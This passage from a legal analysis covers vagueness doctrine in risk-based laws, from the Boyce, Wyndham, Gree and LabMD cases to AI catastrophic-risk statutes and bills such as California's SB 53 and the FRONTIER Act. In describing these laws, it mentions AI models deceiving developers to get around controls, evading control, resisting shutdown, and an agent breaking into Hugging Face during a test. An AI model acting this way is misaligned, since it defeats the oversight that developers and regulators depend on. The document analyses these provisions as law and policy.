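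This reading makes a large difference when experts disagree about a risk. Suppose the alternative was a bridge at the end of several crowded streets. One expert estimates that an explosion would injure 60 people in the tunnel and 20 on the streets. Another estimates 60 in the tunnel and 100 on the streets. If the regulation punished every driver who took the more dangerous route, the company's guilt would depend on which expert the jury believed. Under Clark's reading, a company that honestly accepted the second estimate would not be guilty even if the first was correct, because it did not know of a safer route. The jury would have to decide what the company believed, which is the kind of definite fact Justice Scalia described in *Williams*.

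A company might try to avoid guilt by never comparing routes, so Clark let a willful failure to inquire satisfy the knowledge requirement as well. Otherwise, the requirement would favor the companies that study their own dangers least.

Justice Robert Jackson, joined by two other justices, thought the knowledge requirement did much less than Clark claimed. He noted that "knowingly" normally refers to knowledge of facts, not of law, and he did not think a company could escape liability by showing it had never heard of the regulation. So a company might know every fact about every route and still not know which one the regulation allowed. No route to Brooklyn avoided all the listed dangers, and the regulation did not rank them. Jackson contrasted it with an earlier law that required truckers to take the "shortest practicable route", which gave them distance as a definite starting point. Experts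 could testify about which route was best, but the regulation gave jurors no way to choose between experts who disagreed.

Jackson would have preferred a duty to use "reasonable care" or a "high degree of care". Those phrases are imprecise, but he thought a driver would at least know what to aim for. He probably had the better view of how to write the regulation. Clark confined the regulation to clear cases by requiring proof that the other route was appreciably safer, so a company choosing between two roughly equal routes faced little risk of liability.

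### Why knowledge helps more with notice

The Third Circuit, which heard the case before the Supreme Court did, relied in *United States v. Boyce Motor Lines, Inc* (1951) on an earlier Supreme Court opinion about willful crimes. According to that opinion, requiring willfulness may not make an uncertain definition certain, but it does answer the objection that the law "punishes without warning". How well it answers that objection depends on what the law requires the person to have known.

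| What the person must have known | Example | What can still be unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The truck was carrying carbon bisulphide through a tunnel | Whether the law forbids that |
| The comparative risk | Another practicable route was safer | How much safer it had to be, and at what extra cost |
| That the conduct was illegal | The company knew that the regulation ruled out the tunnel | Whom officials will choose to charge |

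Even the strictest of these requirements does little to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Suppose 100 companies send carbon bisulphide through the tunnel, all knowing of a slightly safer route that takes an hour longer. The word "practicable" does not settle whether an extra hour is too much. If officials may decide that for themselves, they can charge one company and ignore the other 99, even though all 100 had the required knowledge. Requiring proof that a company knew it was breaking the law would protect those that honestly thought an hour was too much, but it would not give officials a standard for choosing which of the others to charge.

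Similarly, even if California's identification law had punished only people who knowingly failed to satisfy a police officer, the officer would still have decided what was enough to satisfy him.

A missing knowledge requirement can still count against a law. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance against loitering with gang members. The lead opinion allowed people to challenge the ordinance on its face partly because it was a criminal law with no intent requirement, unlike the rule in *Hoffman Estates*, which regulated business behavior and required intent. Chicago's ordinance also restricted ordinary people's freedom to stand on a sidewalk, so it is unclear from this comparison how much the missing knowledge requirement mattered.

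### When a civil penalty is worse than a criminal one

In *Dimaya*, the government argued that because deportation is a civil matter, judges should strike down a deportation law only if it is "unintelligible". Justice Kagan and three other justices replied that deportation is so severe that the U.S. Supreme Court had long judged such laws by its strictest vagueness test.

Justice Gorsuch agreed that the strict test applied but thought it strange to single out deportation. Civil laws can also take away a person's home or the license he needs to work, or confine him indefinitely. Gorsuch wrote that such penalties are routinely worse than the punishments for misdemeanors and often harsher than those for felonies. If severity mattered, he thought that was a better reason to demand more clarity in criminal laws than to demand less in civil ones.

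No other justice joined his opinion, so the greater tolerance in *Hoffman Estates* for vague laws with civil penalties remains the law. But the amounts involved support his criticism. Flipside risked at most $500 a day, and the Court was willing to treat the ordinance like a criminal law. In 2016 the Gree companies, which had sold dehumidifiers that caught fire, received a civil penalty of $15.45 million, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025). Under Marshall's list, the Gree penalty still counts as the less severe of the two because it was civil.

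Gorsuch's argument is less persuasive for corporate fines than for his own examples, which were mostly people who lose their homes, their work or their freedom. A large company cannot go to prison, and it may treat a fine of several million dollars as an expense. An order to close the company, or to stop selling its only product, is closer to the penalties that worried him.

### Three breaches at Wyndham

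A 1914 federal statute forbids "unfair" business practices. Its drafters considered listing those practices but decided not to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces the statute. Under a later amendment, a practice is unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

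Since 2005 the FTC has used this statute against companies that fail to protect customers' data from hackers. Nearly all of the early cases settled, but the hotel company Wyndham went to court, which led to the Third Circuit's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015).

In April 2008 hackers broke into a Phoenix hotel's network and guessed passwords until they got into an administrator's account on Wyndham's network. They took unencrypted information on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to an internet address in Russia. In March 2009 hackers took the card details of about 50,000 customers of 39 hotels. According to the FTC, Wyndham did not notice for two months, partly because it had not checked its network for the malicious software used in the first attack. Late in 2009 hackers took the details of about 69,000 customers of 28 hotels, and Wyndham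 learned of it only when a credit card company received complaints. The FTC put the total at more than 619,000 customers and at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, or about $17 per customer.

Wyndham argued that it had no notice of which security measures the law required, and that it was entitled to know the FTC's interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". Courts have used that standard when they defer to an agency's interpretation of a rule, because the agency could often choose any reasonable reading, even one stricter than the best reading, and might change it under a new president. But Wyndham had also repeatedly insisted that the FTC had issued no interpretation that deserved deference. Judge Thomas Ambro answered that the court would then interpret the statute itself, so Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant. In 2024 the Supreme Court told federal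 judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, so more companies will probably be entitled only to the kind of notice Wyndham was.

Ambro wrote that a civil statute regulating business gives too little notice only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". He thought this one passed because it required companies to weigh the probability and likely size of the harm to customers at a given level of security against the costs that customers would bear if the company spent more on security.

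Suppose a better firewall would cost a hotel chain's guests $400,000 a year through higher room rates, and a breach would cost them $5 million. If the firewall cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 20 percent to 5 percent, it saves guests an average of $750,000 a year, and the chain should buy it. If it cuts the chance from 10 percent to 5 percent, it saves only $250,000, and the chain need not. Two honest engineers might disagree about whether the chance is 10 or 20 percent, but they would know what they disagreed about, because the cost of the firewall sets the threshold that words like "serious risk" leave open. The test still leaves some questions of degree, such as whether an injury is "substantial" and how to value the worry and lost time that a stolen card number causes its owner.

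Ambro acknowledged that some cases would be borderline and quoted Justice Holmes's line from *Nash* about a man's fate depending on an estimate of degree. Wyndham was not a borderline case, if the complaint was accurate. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at all at critical points, did not encrypt some customer files and let at least one hotel use "micros" as both the user name and the password for a system made by Micros. Ambro thought that after the second attack it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that a court might find against it.

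Wyndham also had earlier warnings. In 2007 the FTC published a guide that recommended firewalls, strong passwords and a plan for responding to breaches. It had also filed complaints against other companies, and every allegation in its complaint against CardSystems Solutions closely matched one in the case against Wyndham. Ambro conceded that it might be unfair to expect companies in 2008 to study FTC complaints, but Wyndham had not claimed to be unaware of them.

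The decision is good evidence that judges will accept a cost-benefit test of likely harm in a civil law. It is weaker evidence about how precise such a test has to be, since the court decided only that the case could go ahead, not whether Wyndham had broken the law. Much of Wyndham's notice also came from its own breaches, and a company that has never been breached can rely only on published guidance and what has happened to other companies. The judges did not consider arbitrary enforcement, because Wyndham had given it only a few sentences.

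### Dehumidifiers that caught fire

The Consumer Product Safety Act combines a loose risk standard with possible prison terms. A company that makes, imports or sells a consumer product must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission "immediately" once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product either has a defect that "could create a substantial product hazard" or "creates an unreasonable risk of ...". According to Arnold & Porter, the commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours, but it lets a company that is unsure investigate first and presumes that ten working days are enough. A knowing and willful failure to report is a crime, and responsible executives can get up to five years in prison.

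The Act specifies the harm and how much evidence triggers the duty, but not how likely the harm must be. Between 2008 and 2014, the importer Royal Sovereign sold more than 33,000 air conditioners with a drain motor that could short-circuit. *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer, 2026) reports that they have been linked to more than 40 fires and one death. That is roughly one fire for every 800 machines. If a similar importer hears of a single fire, the owner's wiring may be to blame, and the known rate is one in tens of thousands. By the fifth fire with the same burned motor, the wiring is a poor explanation. The Act does not say whether the duty begins with the first fire, the second or the fifth.

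But an importer in doubt can report, which makes the duty much easier to follow. A company that reports too early has obeyed the law, whereas the doctor treating placenta previa had no safe choice. Reporting costs little, although the recall that may follow can be very expensive.

Simon Chu and Charley Loh were executives and part-owners of Gree USA, which imported dehumidifiers made by its Chinese parent. According to the indictment, by September 2012 both men had reports that the machines were defective and could catch fire, and they knew they had to tell the commission immediately. It alleged that they instead kept silent for at least six months and went on selling the machines. Prosecutors thought they did this to avoid the cost of a recall. When the recall came in 2013, the commission said Gree knew of more than 450 reported fires and $19 million in property damage.

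In 2021 Gree USA pleaded guilty, and the Gree companies agreed to pay $91 million. In November 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted Chu and Loh of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the government by obstructing the commission. It acquitted them of wire fraud. The government asked for ten years in prison for each man, and the defense asked for probation. In June 2025 Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months and Loh to 40. She gave each man the same term on both counts, to be served concurrently. They were the first executives to go to prison for failing to report.

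Both men appealed their convictions and sentences to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025). Their convictions do not by themselves show that the Act is clear enough, because judges, not jurors, decide whether a statute is vague. The sentencing disputes that Arnold & Porter describes were about matters such as the victims' financial losses, not the meaning of "unreasonable risk".

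The factors in *Hoffman Estates* would mostly help the government against a claim that the phrase is vague. The Act regulates businesses, and a company can consult the commission, which has also published its reading of "immediately". The prison sentence helps the defendant. The government's best argument is that a defendant must have acted willfully, which in criminal law usually means that he knew he was breaking the law. This requirement answers Jackson's complaint that a person can know all the facts and still not know what the law requires. An executive who receives one ambiguous complaint and honestly decides that it is not reportable should not be guilty of the crime. On the jury's view of the evidence, Chu and Loh did not doubt that they had to report.

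The Act's knowledge requirement protects companies less in civil cases. A company can owe a civil penalty if a reasonable person in its position would have known of the violation, so an honest mistake is not always a defense. Laws usually require less knowledge where the penalty is milder, and this arrangement is probably constitutional. But Gree paid its $15.45 million under the civil part of the Act, where both the risk standard and the knowledge requirement are loose, and Gorsuch's objection best fits that combination.

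The case also shows how much discretion prosecutors have. Gree's Chinese parent got a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government holds back charges as long as the company meets certain conditions. Courthouse News Service reported that a defense lawyer called this the epitome of a two-tiered justice system, since the two American executives went to prison. Prosecutors have the same discretion under clear laws, so the complaint does not prove that the Act is vague. But it illustrates why proof of the defendants' knowledge is little evidence that officials treated similar people alike.

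### "Reasonable" in a court order

Three years after the Wyndham decision, LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, defeated the FTC in a case about the same statute. A LabMD employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal information of about 9,300 patients. In 2016 the FTC ordered the company to set up a security program reasonably designed to protect such information.

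In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. The judges assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's careless security had been unfair. But the order told the company to replace its whole security program with a reasonable one, rather than to stop any particular practice, and the judges found no way to determine what a reasonable program required.

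The court illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical enforcement action. The FTC asks a judge to punish LabMD for leaving out a security measure. The FTC's expert says a reasonable program would include it, and LabMD's expert disagrees. Because the order does not mention the measure, the judge cannot fairly punish the company for omitting it. If the judge instead adds it to the order, the FTC can return the next month with another measure, and the judge would eventually be managing the company's computers.

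The same loose standard of reasonable security was therefore acceptable in a statute but unenforceable in an order. A court applying the statute hears evidence about what a company has already done and decides whether it was unfair. A company that disobeys an order can face penalties for the disobedience itself, so it needs to know beforehand exactly what the order requires. *LabMD* concerned the terms of an order rather than the constitutional rule against vague laws, but both raise much the same concern about notice. The FTC has since written more specific requirements into its data security settlements.

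Atkins (2026) reported that on November 12, 2026, nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and two other companies in a California state court, asking it to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control. A judge who granted this request would have to specify which systems and kinds of work the companies must stop, because an order against "dangerous" development would probably be as hard to enforce as the FTC's order to be reasonable.

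## What AI laws and bills ask developers to estimate

California was the first state to enact a law specifically about catastrophes that the most advanced AI models might cause. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, as SB 53, on September 29, 2025. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill that June, but it was still waiting for the governor's signature. Illinois legislators passed their own version in 2026, and members of Congress proposed several federal ones that year. (Colorado's repealed AI Act and California's AB 2013 deal with other matters, namely discrimination and training data.)

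These laws and bills contain four kinds of provision. Some require a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it, some require it to report an event or a finding, some forbid it to deploy a model above a risk threshold, and some let an official or a judge block a model. Most of the laws and bills define the catastrophe they are meant to prevent in almost the same way.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

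SB 53 applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. California's code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

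The definition also applies only if the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people can get elsewhere in much the same form, and lawful activity by the federal government.

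The size of the harm depends on what counts as a single incident. Suppose a model working unsupervised steals $20 million from each of 100 companies over a year. The $2 billion total qualifies if the thefts count as one incident, but not if each theft is a separate incident. The law firm Akerman, which analyzed the same words in the Illinois bill, found "single incident" ambiguous, along with "expert-level assistance", "materially contribute" and "meaningful human oversight".

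California's definitions do not explain "foreseeable" or "material" or attach a number to either word. "Material" could refer to the likelihood of the disaster alone or to its overall importance. For example, one incident might have a 1 in 100 chance of happening and would kill 60 people, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would kill a million. The first is a hundred times more likely, but its expected death toll is less than one, while the second's is 100. The statute does not indicate which of these risks is more material.

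The main federal proposal, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" and the same casualty and dollar figures. But it replaces "expert-level" help with help that is "not publicly available", and it adds cyber weapons to the list. If a criminal got a model to write new malicious code and used the code to destroy $2 billion of electrical equipment, the federal definition would probably cover the risk, but California's probably would not, because a person directed the attack and the state's list of weapons does not include code.

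### Publishing a plan and following it

SB 53 puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten matters, such as computer security and the use of outside testers. Another is how the developer sets its thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

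So the developer chooses its own thresholds, which can be based on tests of what a model can do. Suppose company A's plan treats a model as dangerous if it doubles the share of biology students who can complete a hazardous laboratory procedure, and company B's plan requires the share to triple. Both companies test models that raise it from 10 percent to 25 percent. Only company A must take the precautions in its plan, yet both have complied with the law. Each company has to estimate the danger when it sets its threshold. After that, its staff mostly have to find out whether a model crosses the threshold, which laboratory tests can show.

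None of the ten items requires a number, so a developer's plan could promise to release a model only if the remaining risk is "acceptable", and its duty to follow the plan would be just as vague. The developer can also raise its thresholds later, as long as it publishes the new plan and its reasons within 30 days.

Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

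The law forbids any frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their plans. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so a developer that honestly believed a false estimate could still violate the law if the estimate was unreasonable.

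The FRONTIER Act has a milder rule, which covers only the reports that developers publish about new models. A developer breaks it by "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement or giving a false impression. For example, a company might announce that its model has no dangerous abilities when its testers had mistakenly examined an older version. California could argue that the company was careless, but the federal rule would not apply unless the company knew about the mistake. The bill repeats California's good-faith exception, which adds little because a developer who knows a statement is inaccurate is rarely making it in good faith.

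California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The FRONTIER Act has the same maximum but counts each day as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored its own plan for a month could owe $30 million.

An Illinois bill, SB 315, adds outside audits by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they are complying. Akerman reports that failing to follow its own plan can cost a developer $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Whether that is a problem depends on the plan, because an auditor can easily check whether company A ran its laboratory test, but not whether a company kept its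 risk "acceptable".

Utah's HB 286 would also have required large developers to publish safety plans, but it died in the state senate in 2026. The White House had called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Whether the benefits outweigh the risk

The FRONTIER Act would go further than the state laws by having someone other than the developer judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety plans. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by that official. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough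 mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $40 billion of benefits a year and thinks the worst plausible disaster would cost $10 trillion. If the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the average yearly loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the average yearly loss is $100 billion and it fails. To be sure of the answer, the verifier would have to know the probability to within a factor of about four and predict the benefits of a model that may not be on sale yet.

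This test resembles the one in the Wyndham case, but the court there compared the cost of better security with the harm it would prevent, while the FRONTIER Act compares a model's total benefits with its total risk. In the example, a $1 million safeguard might halve the risk of disaster and save $5 billion a year on average. A developer that refused to pay for it would clearly fail the Wyndham test but could still pass the FRONTIER Act's, because the model's $40 billion of benefits outweighs its $10 billion of risk even without the safeguard.

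However, the section on verifiers does not directly penalize a developer for failing this test. The fines are for things like not hiring a verifier, denying it access, or not answering its recommendations. The verifier has more at stake, because it can lose its license if models it approved turn out not to meet the standard.

### Reporting an event or a finding

Reporting duties mostly begin after something has happened. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". In the first, somebody steals, alters or gets unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury. In the second, a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. In the third, a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows "materially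 increased catastrophic risk" and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

Only the last kind requires an estimate of risk, because the developer must decide whether the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Illinois bill shortens the 15 days to 72 hours.

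The FRONTIER Act also allows 72 hours, starting when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Its list of incidents is broader because it includes theft of the weights and loss of control even if no one is hurt.

These differences affect which real incidents each text covers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. If nobody was hurt, the breach would fall outside California's category for loss of control but probably within the FRONTIER Act's. The AI Kill Switch Act, a third text, covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It probably would not have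 covered the breach, even though Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

Some reports concern a forecast instead of an event. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds a model is failing the benefit test in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. It must also file a new report within seven days if it decides an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid. Both duties require difficult estimates, but the verifier only has to report them.

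### Not deploying above a threshold

A ban on deployment makes the developer's estimate much more important, because the estimate then determines whether the company can release its product. The clearest example is the version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025. It prohibited deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It covered companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing.

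The Future of Privacy Forum describes this as strict liability, meaning that a company could be liable without being at fault. It adds that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and that those activities had to be a "substantial factor" in causing it. On this account, the developer faced two different questions about likelihood, whether the risk was unreasonable and whether the harm was a probable consequence. A 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death might well be an unreasonable risk, but few people would call the deaths a probable consequence.

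Governor Kathy Hochul could negotiate changes before signing, and these probably removed the ban on the riskiest models. Akerman later described New York's law as a duty to create safety plans and update them every year, with no mention of a ban. Rep. Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, listed the RAISE Act among the state laws that the federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports were meant to displace. Both descriptions would be odd if New York still banned the riskiest models, but they are indirect evidence because neither quotes the amended law.

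The RAISE Act drew on California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to put safety and security measures in place before training a model, and to be able to shut it down completely. The maximum fine would have been 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million, so the maximum fines would have been at least about $10 million and $30 million, the same as New York's later figures.

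An early version of SB 1047 would have made some developers forecast whether it applied to them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the May 2024 text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with fewer if the computing power used "could reasonably be expected" to make it perform as well as a 2024 model above that threshold. The drafters wanted to cover efficient future models. Legislators later replaced this test with the cost figure, which the developer had to assess "reasonably". Before training, developers can estimate computing power more easily than ability, and SB 53, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act all use the 10^26 figure.

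In September 2026 Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a federal duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The senators had not published any text, so it is unclear how likely a harm would have to be before a company had to act. The headline of Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, might suggest a narrower duty that covers only known risks. A company can more easily show what it did about a risk it knew of than about one it should have foreseen.

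The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, uses criteria based on what a model can do, so developers don't have to estimate likelihood. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of these criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the model down. A developer could test for these abilities, though it might be unclear how much a model would have to speed up research to meet the criterion. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until Congress set up a federal agency to deal with the risks.

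### Letting an official or a judge block a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because "present or impending" modifies "risk", "imminent" seems to describe when the risk exists, not how soon the disaster would happen. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon but the work would take three years, the risk would, read literally, be present today. On that reading, almost any model that posed a catastrophic risk would also pose an imminent one.

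In the order, the secretary must give the factual basis for the finding, describe the acts or circumstances that create the risk, and state what would have to change for the order to end. If the secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, staff must apply them first. A developer would therefore know more about what to fix than LabMD did when the FTC ordered it to make its data security reasonable.

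A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding, according to Rep. Trahan's office. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to federal court in Washington. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime. PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill, gives the maximum criminal penalty as a $1 million fine and ten years in prison.

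The willfulness requirement applies to disobeying the order, which would already specify what the developer had to stop, so a developer would not face prison for estimating a risk badly.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed that a judge make this decision. Politico reported on the draft bill in October 2026, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarizes it. The government could block a model only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

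In June 2026, the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, which may help explain why the draft limits who can act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The draft's exact wording matters because accounts of it differ slightly. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the required risk as "near-term", which suggests that the harm must be close. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the draft would also require outside evaluators to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the department within 72 hours. An evaluator studying the three-year weapon might have to report it if "imminent" describes the risk, but probably not if it describes the harm.

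The AI Kill Switch Act relies less on forecasts. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a system after a covered incident. Officials would still have to judge how dangerous the system remained, but they could start from an actual event. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In a letter pressing for a vote, the senators wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Their bill would therefore move at least some of the assessment from companies to the government.

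### The wording compared

In this table, "mass harm" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

| Law or bill | Harm | Likelihood wording | Who estimates | When | Knowledge requirement | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, follow own plan | Mass harm | "Foreseeable and material", plus the developer's thresholds | Developer | Writing the plan; before release; during internal use | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
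| SB 53, false statements | Mass harm | "Foreseeable and material" | Developer | When it makes the statement | None, but an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mass harm | "Foreseeable and material", plus the developer's thresholds | Developer; an auditor checks compliance | Before release; yearly audits from 2028 | None in Akerman's account | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
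| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, deployment ban | "Critical harm" | "Unreasonable risk" | Developer | Before deployment | None (strict liability) | Up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Mass harm | Benefits must outweigh risk | Licensed verifier | At least every six months | None for failing to cooperate | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Mass harm | "Present or impending" | Commerce secretary, then a court | During development, release or internal use | Willfulness, for the crime of disobeying | Suspension; up to $10 million a day; prison |
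| Senate draft | "Catastrophic risks" | Not published | Developer, then officials | Design and release | Not published | Government may block release |
| Anthropic's draft | Mass harm | "Foreseeable, imminent" | Evaluator and Commerce Department, then a judge | Release or use | None reported | Suspension |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered incidents | None; an incident must have occurred | Homeland Security | After the incident | None reported | Shutdown; up to $20 million a day for defying an order |

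Under the state laws, the developer makes the main estimate, and the fines are civil. The federal proposals give more of this work to outsiders. They could lead to the suspension of a company's main product, a much more severe consequence, but only after someone other than the developer had made a finding about the risk. Under the RAISE Act's original ban and the Senate draft, by contrast, a developer would have to decide for itself, before release, whether its precautions were enough.

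### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that the old Congress has not passed when the new one meets in January 2027 will lapse. President Trump could still veto new bills, and he has dismissed calls to slow down AI.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as still in committee in September, and the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. Trahan has since been rewriting it, and Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it with her, had not agreed to the changes by December 1. She wants to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on developers in areas such as transparency, audits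 and incident reports. Her new outline would keep stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text, so the definition of an imminent catastrophic risk might also change.

In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the Senate negotiators' bill within a week. Crowell & Moring's November 18 survey of frontier safety proposals did not include it. Anthropic's bill was still an early private draft in November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass his kill switch bill before the session ends.

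Among the state laws, California's is in force, and the main duties in Illinois begin on January 1, 2028.

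## Vagueness claims against AI and online-safety laws so far

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a law about AI catastrophes is too vague. The closest cases are lawsuits against three state laws on other subjects. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued over a California law on training data and a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued over a California law on children's use of the internet. In each case the challenger argued that the law was vague and violated the right to free speech.

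### Why companies add a free speech claim

Judges require more clarity from laws that might discourage speech. In *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), a precedent xAI cites, the U.S. Supreme Court considered an oath in which teachers in Washington State promised to promote respect for the flag. The justices noted that even criticizing the design of the state's own flag might break the promise. A careful teacher would therefore avoid such criticism, although the First Amendment protects it.

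This stricter test offsets the extra tolerance that *Hoffman Estates* gives to civil laws that regulate businesses. A company facing only civil penalties therefore has a strong reason to argue that the law restricts or compels its speech. xAI argued in its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that due process demands more clarity "especially when trade-secrets and speech rights are at stake". One of its lawyers, Adam Sieff, also represented NetChoice.

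A law that makes a company publish something clearly affects speech. In its Colorado complaint, xAI argued that the state would also compel speech by making it change Grok's training and answers (Cahill 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). If judges agreed, the stricter test for laws that affect speech could apply to almost any law about how a chatbot behaves.

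xAI does not always claim vagueness. In July 2026 it challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case, lists only First Amendment claims. The ban describes the forbidden image in physical terms, which may explain the omission. The judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and xAI appealed.

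### A "high-level summary" of training data

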